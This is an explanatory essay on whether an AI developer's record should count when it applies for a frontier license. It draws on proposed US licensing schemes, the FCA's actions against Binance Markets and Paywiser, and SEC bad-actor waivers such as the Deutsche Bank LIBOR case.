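# Past conduct of an AI developer as grounds for denying a frontier license

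## What it means to judge a license applicant by its record

A license is government permission that a person or company must have before carrying on an activity. Banks, airlines, power plants and drug manufacturers all need some form of license. Since 2023, researchers and legislators have proposed licensing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies would need a frontier license to develop or release such models. No statute requires one yet, so the grounds on which an agency could refuse one are still undecided.

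Licensing agencies usually want to know whether the product or activity is safe enough and whether the applicant can be trusted with it. They use a fitness test to decide the second question. Much of the evidence comes from the applicant's record, which is what it did and said before the decision, including how it corrected its failures. An entity-level fitness test covers the company as a whole, not just one model or executive.

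### Refusal and fines

A license differs from ordinary enforcement mainly in its timing. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues describe enforcement by a supervisory authority as penalizing violations after they happen, and licensing as a way to prevent them. (Several of them worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which would have needed the license.) In the industries they cite, anyone who wants to do something hazardous must first get permission, then report regularly to the government and follow safety rules.

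An authority normally has to prove that a company broke a particular rule before it can impose a fine, and the company can stay in business after paying. With a license, the applicant has to show that it meets the conditions. It may fail without having broken any law, and a refusal stops everything it would have done under the license. For a company whose whole business is training frontier models, that could mean closing down or moving abroad.

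So a fact can justify a fine but not the denial of a license, or the reverse. An authority cannot fine a company for a false public statement that broke no law, but the statement may bear on whether the company should be running a dangerous activity. A large but isolated breach may deserve a heavy fine and still be a poor reason to deny the company a license.

One argument for acting in advance is that some harms are too large to compensate. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues from corporate law that liability insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to compensate the victims afterwards, which nobody can do after a catastrophe. This supports requiring a license but does not by itself justify considering the applicant's history, since testing every model before release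 would also be acting in advance.

Authorities have other measures besides fines and refusal. Anderljung and colleagues mention publishing offenders' names, revoking a license, and barring individuals from serving as directors or officers of public companies, as American securities law allows. Revocation is in one respect easier to justify than a first refusal, because the agency has watched the license holder under rules that the holder knew. When developers apply for the first frontier licenses, nearly everything in their records will predate the rules.

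### Licensing a company or approving a model

A government could examine the applicant's product rather than its character. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes adapting American aircraft certification to AI, calls this approval regulation, under which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments on that product. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft this way, and the Food and Drug Administration does the same for drugs. Under the proposal, a developer would need authorization before a very large training run. During training, the regulator would list requirements and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. The developer could release the model if the results met the requirements. None of these steps depends on the developer's history, but the developer supplies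 much of the evidence, and a regulator that doubted the developer would have reason to doubt the results.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that regulation should start from the company, partly because companies are a steadier target than models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). That same month, OpenAI released a first version of o1, which improved its answers by using more computation when responding. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly would have fallen outside the bill. The paper offers sample wording that would cover any entity spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly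 capable AI, and it counts five to ten frontier firms in the United States.

The other part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case bears more directly on fitness. They liken frontier AI to banking rather than to drug manufacturing. A failure in a bank's internal processes can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, while a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later. They list failures that no test of a model would catch. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, hire carelessly and let an insider sabotage its safety systems, or secretly abolish an internal governance mechanism meant to prevent such failures.

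Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections to entity-based rules. The first is that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but courts and banking regulators have long had doctrines for treating related companies as one, and there are so few firms that the trick would be obvious. The harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based rules might then be inadequate by themselves, and say they have no very good answer as to what else to do.

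They take no position on what the rules should require. The options they outline range from disclosure duties, through mandatory risk protocols and a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to operating licenses and continuous inspection modeled on nuclear power. A government could adopt any of these without considering a company's past conduct. Their argument establishes that an agency should look at security, staffing and governance, and an inspector can examine the current state of all three. Inspection can't establish whether a company will keep following its procedures under commercial pressure or whether the inspector has seen everything, and the company's record can help an agency judge both.

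### What the licensing proposals asked of developers

The early licensing proposals dealt almost entirely with present and future practice. Anderljung and colleagues describe a license to deploy a model widely and perhaps another to develop it. An applicant for a deployment license would show that it complies with safety standards, including risk assessments, scrutiny by outside experts and monitoring after release. A development license could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. A footnote in their white paper leaves open whether the license should attach to the activity or to the entity.

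The white paper discusses past conduct under enforcement. Anderljung and colleagues say an authority could deny market access in egregious cases, such as when a company repeatedly releases models useful to cybercriminals, causes billions of dollars in damage and ignores explicit instructions from its regulator. Few people would object to excluding such a company, but the example gives little help in judging a developer that broke a promise no regulator had asked for.

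In September 2023 the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a one-page framework he had written with Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with an independent oversight body and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit companies seeking licenses. The framework contains nothing about an applicant's past conduct, and its strict conflict-of-interest rules apply to the oversight body's staff.

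Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, begins with the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he then returned. Smith treats the episode as evidence that self-regulation has limits. He recommends license conditions covering information security, model evaluation, and safeguards and monitoring after release. He therefore uses a governance crisis at a developer to argue for licensing, but not as a criterion for deciding who gets a license.

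Three years later, the license is still a proposal. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to certain models. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that the order expressly rules out reading that framework as authority for mandatory licensing. Some officials had earlier spoken publicly of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. When the government restricted Anthropic's releases in June 2026, there was no licensing statute for it to rely on. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups under transparency, safety frameworks and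 incident reporting.

Several proposals in Congress come closer, though none had become law by 1 December 2026:

- The FRONTIER Act would license the independent organizations that assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and in November one of its two lead authors, the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, was reworking it, as Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).
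- A Senate draft would give Washington the power to block unsafe models, a power over products, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require companies to obtain government authorization for qualifying advanced models, and they could lose it. Tom's Guide, in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, described the bill as still in committee.
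- Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would make every AI company hold a federal charter to do business in the United States, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026).

Jayapal's plan is the clearest entity-level license among them, although it is a framework and not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) gives the main conditions. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and charters would need reapproval every ten years. These conditions, too, mostly concern how a company must be built and run from then on. A company's record could count at reapproval, because there would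 then be ten years of sworn certifications to compare with what the company did.

### Why look at a record at all

The most familiar reason to judge an applicant by its record is that past conduct helps predict future conduct. A company that skipped safety tests when a competitor was about to release may do it again, particularly if the same people work under the same incentives. The record becomes less predictive as managers leave and controls change. A licensing agency also lacks the statistics that an insurer has from millions of drivers. With only five to ten frontier firms, it has to judge each one individually.

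A record also helps an agency decide whether to believe the application. The public now depends on large developers to discover their models' capabilities and risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this reliance disturbing, and expect it to last even if governments regulate firmly and independent auditing grows greatly. If they are right, a developer that has misled officials has weakened the evidence that it meets every other condition of its license, and it makes little difference whether what it hid was harmful. An old untruth would matter less if the agency could check more for itself through audits and government testing.

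Refusing a license can also deter other companies by showing them the consequences of misconduct. Anderljung and colleagues count deterrence among the purposes of enforcement, though they connect it with penalties and public announcements. It is a weaker reason for refusing a first license. A refusal cannot deter conduct that took place before anyone knew it would count against an applicant, although it may influence what companies do next. Where few firms compete, they may also doubt that an agency would ever exclude one of them.

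Which facts matter most can depend on which of these reasons an official has in mind. In a hypothetical case, a developer applies for a license. Last year it released two models without the outside testing it had promised, and the same managers still run its releases. It also told the agency that it had completed a security review when it had only begun one, though the review later found no problem. Five years ago its founders concealed a serious theft of data, but they have since left, and their successors disclosed everything and rebuilt the controls. An official trying to predict the developer's behavior would focus on the missing tests. One deciding whether to trust the application would start with the false claim about the security review, even though it proved harmless. For deterrence, the old theft could matter most, because overlooking it would suggest to other developers that they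 can escape the consequences of concealment by changing management.

The reason for counting a record against an applicant also affects how the applicant can recover. New managers and better controls can address the concern that it will repeat past misconduct, while independent checks can help if the regulator doubts its statements. But if the regulator refuses a license to deter others, nothing the applicant does afterwards fully removes the ground for refusal, which is a good reason to be wary of relying on deterrence alone.

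### Kinds of conduct and degrees of proof

The relevant conduct by frontier developers consists mainly of broken commitments, misleading statements and governance crises. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety or transparency that no law required the company to make. A recent example is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. As Common Dreams notes, six AI and chip companies signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026, and it binds none of them. A company breaks a commitment when it fails to do what it promised. If it announces beforehand that it is withdrawing the promise, it has changed its policy rather than broken a commitment, though critics may still dislike the change. One drawback of counting broken commitments is that a rival that never promised anything keeps a clean record.

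A statement can mislead by being false or by leaving out a fact that would change its meaning. Lawyers call misleading a regulator "lack of candor", which includes withholding what the regulator needed to know, whether or not the underlying conduct was unlawful. Misleading statements to customers or the press are weaker evidence of how a company treats officials, but they still bear on how truthful it is.

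Governance crises are harder to classify. The term covers a breakdown in how a company controls itself, such as a struggle between the board and the chief executive or the collapse of an internal safety body. A crisis need not involve misconduct, since a board that dismisses a chief executive may be doing its job. The secretly abolished safeguard in Ball and Ramakrishnan's list is a clearer case, because the company both removes a control and hides the removal.

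How firmly the facts are established matters as much as the kind of conduct they involve. An allegation is a claim that no neutral body has tested, and it may come from a former employee, a journalist, a competitor or a plaintiff. It is still only an allegation when an official investigation begins. Lau and colleagues report that congressional Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. That plan is a reason to expect evidence, but it proves nothing about any company. An admission is a company's acknowledgment of a fact. It is usually reliable about what happened but less so about why, because the company chooses the words. A finding is the conclusion of a court or agency that had the power to weigh the evidence and gave the company a chance to answer. Many disputes end in settlements in which the company pays and admits nothing, and such a settlement is not a finding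 unless the court or agency also made one.

A finding is the safest basis for refusal, but it can take years, and a frontier developer may release several generations of models in the meantime. Admissions come faster, but a licensing agency that held every disclosed incident against the company that reported it would soon receive fewer reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan identified a similar problem in another setting. They warned that if dangerous properties in a model triggered regulation, developers would have a motive to avoid looking for them.

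## Binance and the British test of a financial firm's integrity

British financial law already contains a detailed test of whether a company itself is fit to be licensed. A company needs permission to carry on a regulated financial activity in the United Kingdom, and for most companies the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) decides whether to grant it. Banks and insurers also answer to the Prudential Regulation Authority. In June 2021 the FCA used the test against the British subsidiary of Binance, then the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world. Its most serious complaint was that the subsidiary had not answered official questions, and it did not accuse the subsidiary of defrauding anyone.

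### The threshold conditions

Schedule 6 to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* sets out threshold conditions, which a firm must meet to obtain permission and keep meeting afterwards. Five apply to a firm that the FCA alone supervises. Three concern the location of its offices, its resources (including skilled staff) and its business model. The other two, suitability and effective supervision, relate most closely to whether the firm can be trusted.

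To be suitable, a firm must be "a fit and proper person having regard to all the circumstances". The Schedule lists some of these circumstances, such as the firm's connections with other people and companies and the risk that criminals could use its business. The FCA must also consider whether the firm has complied with its requests for information and "the manner of that compliance", so handing over documents only after months of evasion can count against a firm. Another circumstance is whether the managers "have acted and may be expected to act with probity", meaning honesty. The statute therefore makes past conduct relevant and ties it to a prediction of future conduct. *COND 2.5 Suitability*, the chapter on this condition in the FCA's Handbook of rules and guidance, reproduces a shorter version in which managers simply "act with probity".

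Effective supervision concerns whether the regulator can see what a firm is doing. The FCA considers how complex the firm's products are, how it organizes its business, and whether its group or its "close links" would hinder supervision. A close link exists between a parent and a subsidiary, or wherever one company holds 20 percent or more of another's votes or capital. Under the FCA's *COND 2.3 Effective supervision*, officials ask whether they are likely to receive adequate information from the firm and those linked to it, and whether the group's structure and geographical spread might hinder this. The 20 percent rule comes from a European directive that followed the 1991 collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had hidden fraud behind a structure that no national supervisor could see in full.

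A firm can fail this condition without having done anything wrong. It may fail just because an affiliate is in a country whose laws would prevent the FCA from supervising the firm properly. If a firm refuses to answer the FCA's questions, the refusal is itself the evidence that it fails the condition.

### What the FCA weighs about a firm

The guidance on suitability gives a long list of examples. Those that look backwards include whether the firm:

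- has been open and cooperative with the FCA and every other regulator it has dealt with;
- has a criminal conviction, or a connection with someone who has one, with particular attention to dishonesty, fraud and financial crime, in Britain or abroad;
- is or was the subject of an investigation or enforcement proceedings by a regulator, an exchange, a professional body or a government agency;
- has broken financial services law, a regulator's rules, a code of practice or a relevant industry standard;
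- has lost a license for any trade or business, or failed to get one.

Other examples concern present arrangements, such as the board's skills, controls against financial crime, and hiring procedures designed to keep out dishonest staff.

No item on the list is decisive by itself. The FCA may take an investigation into account even while it is open, but it commits to considering the firm's part in it and any outcome. This differs from the American rules under which certain convictions automatically disqualify a firm.

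The fourth item is the most suggestive for AI developers, because a code of practice or industry standard need not have the force of law. The FCA considers the code's status and whether the firm "flouted or ignored" it. An agency could treat a developer's broken voluntary commitment similarly. The comparison is imperfect, since an industry code sets one standard for many firms, while a company's own promise applies only to that company.

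The guidance focuses on the firm, and a separate regime covers individuals in senior roles, but doubts about an individual can still lead the FCA to refuse the firm authorisation. In 2023 the FCA refused an application from Ashraf Wealth Management because it was not satisfied that the only proposed adviser, who was also one of the two shareholders, was fit and proper. When a firm has a single adviser, judging the firm is in practice nearly the same as judging that person. The Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the FCA's decisions, agreed with the refusal the following year, as FIN.'s *Tribunal backs FCA refusal of authorisation application on fit and proper grounds* reports.

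International banking standards are similar. The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree common rules, expects a licensing authority to examine a bank's ownership and governance and the fitness of its directors and senior managers. Under the committee's Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision, a criminal record or an adverse regulatory judgment can make a person unfit, and the structure of the bank's wider corporate group must not hinder supervision. The authority can reject an application if its information is inadequate, and can revoke a license that it granted on false information.

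The European Central Bank (ECB), which grants banking licenses in the euro area, examines both managers and significant shareholders, according to its guide to license applications. Its guide to fit and proper assessments treats good repute as something a person either has or lacks, so managers of small and large banks must meet the same standard. Pending proceedings can count as well as concluded ones. The Basel Committee and the ECB both judge a bank's integrity largely by the people who run or own it. The British suitability condition includes those people but applies to the firm itself, which makes it the closer model for a test of AI developers as companies.

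### From application to appeal

The applicant has to satisfy the regulator. Under Part 4A of the Act, *Permission to carry on regulated activities*, the FCA "must ensure that the person concerned will satisfy, and continue to satisfy" the threshold conditions, so officials can refuse if they remain unsure.

An application states which activities the firm wants to carry on and supplies any other information the FCA reasonably requires. The FCA can ask for more at any time before it decides, and can specify how the applicant must verify it. As the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* stood in October 2023, the FCA had six months to decide on a complete application and at most twelve on an incomplete one. The applicant may withdraw any time before the decision. An earlier refusal can count against a firm, so a firm that expects to be refused has good reason to withdraw. The number of formal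 refusals will therefore understate how often the test keeps firms out.

If the FCA proposes to refuse an application, section 55X of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* requires it to send a warning notice. If it goes ahead, it sends a decision notice, and the applicant may then refer the matter to the Tribunal. The Tribunal hears evidence and makes its own findings of fact. In licensing cases, it then decides whether the FCA's decision fell within the range of reasonable decisions open to it, as the Upper Tribunal explained in *Stephen Grant Forster v The Financial Conduct Authority*. It must either dismiss the challenge or send the case back to the FCA with directions.

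Forster had worked in financial services for more than fifty years. The FCA withdrew his permission because he had failed to file regulatory returns, and in April 2026 the Upper Tribunal upheld the finding that he no longer met the suitability condition. A firm or sole trader can therefore fail the suitability condition by neglecting routine reporting.

The sequence changes when a firm already has permission. Under its *COND 1.2 Purpose*, the FCA may act on its own initiative if a firm is failing, or is likely to fail, a threshold condition. It can impose restrictions that take effect immediately and hear the firm's objections later, the route it took with Binance.

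### The questions Binance Markets left unanswered

Binance acquired its British permission by buying EddieUK, a company that had held permission since April 2018 to advise on, arrange and deal in investments. According to the FCA's *First Supervisory Notice* (2021), EddieUK notified the regulator of the takeover on 27 April 2020, and the regulator approved it on 29 May. The company changed its name to Binance Markets Limited and kept its permissions.

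In June 2020 the firm applied to register as a cryptoasset business, which the money-laundering rules separately required. It promised in writing not to offer cryptoasset services in the meantime unless the FCA told it that transitional rules allowed them. The FCA was concerned that the firm might be advertising itself as authorized to offer cryptoassets. The firm corrected the advertising and accepted a formal requirement to stop describing itself as a regulated platform for trading them. In October the FCA banned the sale of crypto derivatives (contracts whose value follows that of a cryptoasset) to retail customers. It later noticed that binance.com, the group's global website, appeared to offer such products with no obvious barrier to customers in Britain.

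The FCA formally demanded information from the firm twice in 2021, first on 15 April under the money-laundering rules and again on 17 May under section 165 of the Act, which obliges authorized firms to supply what the regulator reasonably requires. Both times it asked for the trading names and functions of every company in the group worldwide, and both times the firm did not supply them. In response to the first demand, the firm said that some questions about the group were not appropriate or "in any way relevant" to its application, because the other companies were not involved in the British business.

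The FCA also asked which company a British customer was dealing with when trading on binance.com. The firm first objected that the website operated from outside the United Kingdom and was therefore outside the territorial scope of the money-laundering rules. In its second reply, it said it was unsure whether the website offered certain products to retail or business customers, and it again failed to name the company behind the site. The FCA's third set of questions was about Binance Stock Tokens. The firm at first failed to clarify their legal status and referred the FCA to a third party, but it gave more information when the FCA asked again.

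The firm's objection had some basis. The FCA's notice contains no finding that binance.com broke British law, and a regulator that could ask about anything and treat every refusal as unfitness could exclude any firm it disliked. But the effective supervision condition expressly covers a firm's group and its close links, so the identity of the company behind the website was relevant even if the website itself was outside the FCA's jurisdiction. The FCA was also fairly careful about the basis of its finding. Principle 11 of its Principles for Businesses requires firms to deal with regulators openly and cooperatively. In finding against the firm on supervision, the FCA relied on an apparent breach of that principle only for the second demand, which it had made under the Act.

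The FCA concluded from the two sets of replies that it was unlikely to receive adequate information from the firm and its affiliates, apparently in part because of the group's complex structure and geographical spread. It considered the firm "not capable of being effectively supervised". The FCA found this particularly worrying because the group sold complex, high-risk products on an enormous scale. It estimated ordinary trading on binance.com that June at between $11 billion and $38 billion a day. Its other two grounds for acting were consumer protection and the firm's failure to carry on any regulated activity for at least twelve months.

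### A restriction on a permission the firm was not using

From 25 June 2021, Binance Markets could not carry on any regulated activity without the FCA's written consent. It had until 30 June to publish a notice of this restriction on binance.com and in Binance's apps, remove its advertising, and confirm in writing that it had done both. It also had to preserve all its records on British consumers and keep them in the United Kingdom.

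The FCA restricted an existing permission rather than refusing an application or revoking the permission, so the firm kept its permission but could not use it. A member of the FCA's staff made the decision, which took effect immediately. The firm then had until 13 July to object in writing and 28 days to go to the Tribunal. An applicant facing refusal would have received a warning first.

The FCA's enforcement guide, which the notice summarizes, lists what officials should consider before acting this quickly. They look at whether false information seems deliberately misleading or mistaken, and at the firm's history and compliance culture. They also consider whether the firm discovered the problem itself, whether it told the FCA promptly and what it has done to fix it. Under a similar guide, an AI developer would get some credit for reporting its own incident, which would ease the worry that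 punishing disclosed incidents will discourage disclosure.

The restriction did Binance little harm. Its British subsidiary had no regulated business to lose, and in a notice required by the FCA, it told customers that nothing changed for users of binance.com. An equivalent order against a frontier developer could stop its main business. The case is therefore good authority for acting on unanswered questions, but it gives much weaker support for closing a company because of them.

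### Whether later events bore out the judgment

In an August 2021 update to its *Consumer warning on Binance Markets Limited and the Binance Group* (2021), the FCA recorded that the firm had complied with all the requirements, but the restrictions stayed in place. Obeying the order to stop trading had not given the FCA the information it had asked for.

The next year, Bifinity, a Binance company, agreed to lend $36 million to Eqonex, the parent of Digivault, a registered British cryptoasset business. Eqonex could repay the loan in shares, and the agreement gave Bifinity certain contractual rights over Eqonex. According to the FCA's *Recent statements by Binance and Eqonex Limited*, people and companies in the Binance group may have become beneficial owners of Digivault as a result. The FCA had no power to assess their fitness before the deal closed. It could only suspend or cancel Digivault's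 registration afterwards, if it was not satisfied that the firm or its owner was fit and proper.

Unlike the rules for Digivault, the rules for EddieUK required approval before a takeover. A frontier license would need the same approval requirement. Otherwise a company whose own application would probably fail could gain influence over a licensed developer through a loan or an investment, and the agency would have to choose between accepting the new owner and shutting down a developer that had done nothing wrong.

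Binance Markets eventually asked the FCA to cancel its permissions, which the FCA did on 30 May 2023. No company in the group was then authorized or registered to conduct regulated business in Britain. Because the firm had requested the cancellation, it did not settle whether the firm was fit to be authorized.

In November 2023 Binance Holdings, which operated the global exchange, pleaded guilty in the United States to offenses involving money-laundering controls, unlicensed money transmission and sanctions, and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. Changpeng Zhao, the group's founder, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective program against money laundering and resigned as chief executive. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

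The plea supports the FCA's judgment on one important point. American prosecutors had established that Binance publicly claimed to block American customers while keeping many of the most valuable ones on binance.com. In 2021, the FCA had been trying to find out which company served which customers through that website. However, the plea concerned American law and American customers, and it does not show that the British subsidiary broke British rules.

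The FCA had concluded that it could not get the information it needed from Binance. That was a fair conclusion in June 2021 whether the firm was hiding crimes or merely being stubborn. If the missing answers were innocent, Binance could have supplied them and asked the FCA to lift the restrictions.

The later facts make the earlier decision to approve the takeover harder to defend. The conduct that Binance admitted went back to 2017, so it was already under way when the FCA let the group acquire EddieUK, about a month after receiving notice. No court had yet made a finding against Binance. A clean record may only mean that nobody has finished investigating, a particular danger with the first applicants for a new kind of license.

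If a Binance company applied for British permission again, the FCA could consider the American conviction under its suitability guidance, which covers foreign offenses and connected companies. The conviction would not automatically bar the applicant. Officials would have to decide how much they could still infer from it about a group with a different chief executive, and whether the group would now answer the questions it had avoided in 2021.

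### Candor in recent British decisions

In June 2024, the FCA refused on similar grounds to authorize EAK Group, a small firm. Its reasons, recorded in the Upper Tribunal's *EAK v FCA*, were that the company had not shown the cooperation expected of a regulated firm and had refused to provide information on request. EAK referred the decision to the Tribunal, where the judge dismissed the challenge in March 2025, holding in *E.A.K. Group Ltd v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) that the refusal was reasonably open to the FCA. The FCA can therefore deny authorization to a firm that refuses to answer its questions, as well as restrict one it has already authorized.

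The FCA went further against Paywiser, a payments company that already had customers. In April 2024 officials questioned it about serving crypto firms on the FCA's public warning list. Paywiser replied that it had decided to leave the sector and had suspended all transactions with its crypto clients. In July a senior manager told officials that the firm had dropped all its crypto customers. In May 2025 a crypto exchange gave the FCA records showing more than 3,000 transactions since November 2021 on an account in Paywiser's name.

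Before confronting the firm with the records, officials asked again about its activities. At a meeting in July 2025, the same manager said that the account was meant to help the firm learn about crypto and that about £730 had gone into it. According to the FCA's *First Supervisory Notice* (2025), deposits had come to roughly £195 million. Paywiser then attributed all the trading to an affiliate in Hong Kong, although the manager had said a year earlier that the company was not part of a group. To support this claim, it sent minutes of a 2021 board meeting and described the file as a scan of a paper original. The file appeared to the FCA to be a digital document created less than three hours before the firm sent it.

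On 7 October 2025 the FCA barred Paywiser from serving any customer without the regulator's written consent. The FCA considered that some of the manager's statements appeared to be a deliberate attempt to mislead. These conclusions are provisional. FCA staff made the decision, and Paywiser had two weeks to respond. The firm had already told the regulator that it knew of no inconsistency in its answers. The case also fell under the electronic money rules, which set their own conditions on sound management and fit owners.

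Paywiser had spent the previous year repairing its controls against financial crime, and it told the FCA in September that it had finished. The FCA accepted that the firm appeared to have made progress. But the firm had failed to disclose the crypto trading throughout the repairs, and the FCA thought this cast doubt on whether they had worked. The FCA learned of the trading from the exchange, not from Paywiser's reports. It had also relied on an outside source earlier, when it compared the firm's customer lists with a former bank's records and found at least nine customers missing.

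Good conduct elsewhere may not make up for misleading the regulator. In a 2024 case, witnesses told the Tribunal that a man seeking FCA approval had behaved with fitness and propriety at a firm called Saranac, and the Tribunal counted this in his favor. Lewis Silkin's *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA decision notice rejecting application for approval* (2024) explains that his dishonesty and lack of candor significantly outweighed this evidence, and that the Tribunal noted his lack of remorse. Concealment can also affect whether a firm recovers its legal costs. The Tribunal refused a £1.1 million costs claim by BriceAmery Capital, a small investment firm whose director had concealed identity documents from the FCA. Solicitors Journal's *Tribunal refuses £1.1m costs claim against FCA in BriceAmery Capital case* reports the judge's ruling that the firm's own conduct would have prevented any award.

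A large company can answer such findings by blaming the individuals involved. The Upper Tribunal considered that argument in a case about Banque Havilland, a bank since renamed Rangecourt, where a director and employees had prepared a document describing a market manipulation strategy. According to the summary of *Rangecourt SA v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the judge had to decide whether this work was part of the bank's business and whether the individuals' conduct counted as the bank's own. The law firm CMS reports that the Tribunal upheld the FCA's decision that the bank, its former London chief executive and a former employee had all acted without integrity. Both men received fines and prohibition orders, and the bank was fined £4 million.

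## Repeat offenders and waivers in American finance

The FCA decides case by case how much a firm's record matters. American securities law often starts from a fixed rule under which a company automatically loses certain privileges if it is subject to a conviction, injunction or order of a listed kind. This loss is called disqualification, and the company can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, for a waiver. Financial firms with publicly traded parents almost always kept their privileges between 2003 and 2014, although the system looks stricter than the British one.

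### What a disqualified company loses

A company that wants to sell shares or bonds must normally register with the SEC and make detailed disclosures. Registration alone can cost millions of dollars, according to *Why We Need the SEC's 'Bad Actor' Waivers* (Knight, 2015). Companies that seem to pose little risk of fraud may use quicker procedures, but they lose this option if they are disqualified. A disqualified company stays in business and can still raise money, but with more paperwork and closer supervision.

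Rule 506, one of the quicker procedures, lets companies sell securities privately without registering them. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to keep felons and other "bad actors" out of these sales, and the SEC adopted Rule 506(d) in July 2013. The grounds for disqualification listed in the Federal Register's *Disqualification of Felons and Other Bad Actors from Rule 506 Offerings* (2013) include criminal convictions, court injunctions, final orders of certain regulators, and suspension or expulsion from the industry's self-regulatory bodies. They also include some of the SEC's own orders, among them, according to the SEC's *Waivers of Disqualification under Regulation A and Rules 505 and 506*, orders to stop violating the antifraud provisions that require intent.

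Urska Velikonja, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a House subcommittee that the rule disqualifies both the offender and any company in which the offender owns or controls 20 percent or more of the stock (*Written Testimony of Urska Velikonja*, 2019). British law uses the same threshold for close links. Only events after the rule took effect trigger disqualification, but companies have to disclose earlier ones to investors. An AI agency could copy this compromise for conduct that predates its own rules.

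Since 2005 the SEC has also allowed the largest companies, known as "well-known seasoned issuers", to sell securities without waiting for officials to review their registration statements. A company loses this status automatically if it or a subsidiary has been guilty of certain crimes in the past three years. The news report *SEC official defends Royal Bank of Scotland waiver to Congress* notes that violating the civil antifraud laws can have the same effect. Section 9 of the Investment Company Act contains another disqualification, but the two that have openly divided the SEC's commissioners concern raising money.

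### How a company asks for a waiver

A company seeking a waiver has to show "good cause". The SEC (2014) puts the burden on well-known issuers to show that the misconduct does not affect their ability to produce reliable disclosures. On 14 January 2014, a court entered a judgment against the Japanese securities unit of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) for felony wire fraud. RBS applied for a waiver by letter on 27 March, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Grants Waiver to RBS from Being Ineligible Issuer under Rule 405*, and received it within a month. The commissioners split three to two, according to MLex's *SEC grants RBS relief after Libor fraud conviction* (2014).

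SEC staff decide most waiver requests, which go to the commissioners only if one of them asks for a vote. Velikonja lists four factors the staff consider: whether an executive charged with fraud is still at the company, how long the misconduct lasted, what the company has done to correct it, and how much harm a refusal would cause to the company or to others. She considers the last factor the most problematic. Unlike the other three, it does not help predict whether the company will offend again.

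Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Bad Actor Disqualification Act of 2019* notes that waiver requests are not public at first and that a company can withdraw one that looks likely to fail. Published decisions therefore understate the number of refusals, as they do in Britain.

Waivers are part of the system's design, so granting them does not by itself show that the SEC is lenient. Velikonja explains that the triggers for disqualification are deliberately too broad because nobody knows in advance which offenders will reoffend. Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC from 2013, made the same point in a March 2015 speech that Knight quotes. The two sides disagree about whether the SEC grants waivers to the right companies.

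### Deutsche Bank after its subsidiary's conviction

In April 2015 a British subsidiary of Deutsche Bank agreed to plead guilty to manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate used worldwide. Traders had colleagues submit false rates, then traded with universities, charities and other institutions that didn't know about the manipulation. The parent would have lost its status as a well-known seasoned issuer because of the conviction, but on 1 May a majority of the SEC's commissioners granted a waiver.

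Kara Stein, a Democratic commissioner, dissented. She wrote in *Dissenting Statement in the Matter of Deutsche Bank AG, Regarding WKSI* that the scheme had lasted nearly a decade and involved dozens of employees in New York, Frankfurt, Tokyo, London and elsewhere. The waiver was the bank's third of its kind in eight years. Since 2004 the bank had also admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters, settled a case about misleading investors, and faced action for improperly influencing its research analysts. She concluded that this history undermined the bank's promise to behave well in future.

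Stein also argued that the crime was relevant to the privilege. The false rates had made the bank look more creditworthy and profitable than it was, which affected its financial results and disclosures, and she saw no basis for believing that its later disclosures would be accurate. This is an argument about nexus, the link between past misconduct and the activity a regulator is asked to permit. Lying about interest rates mattered because well-known issuers sell securities using disclosures that no official has reviewed beforehand.

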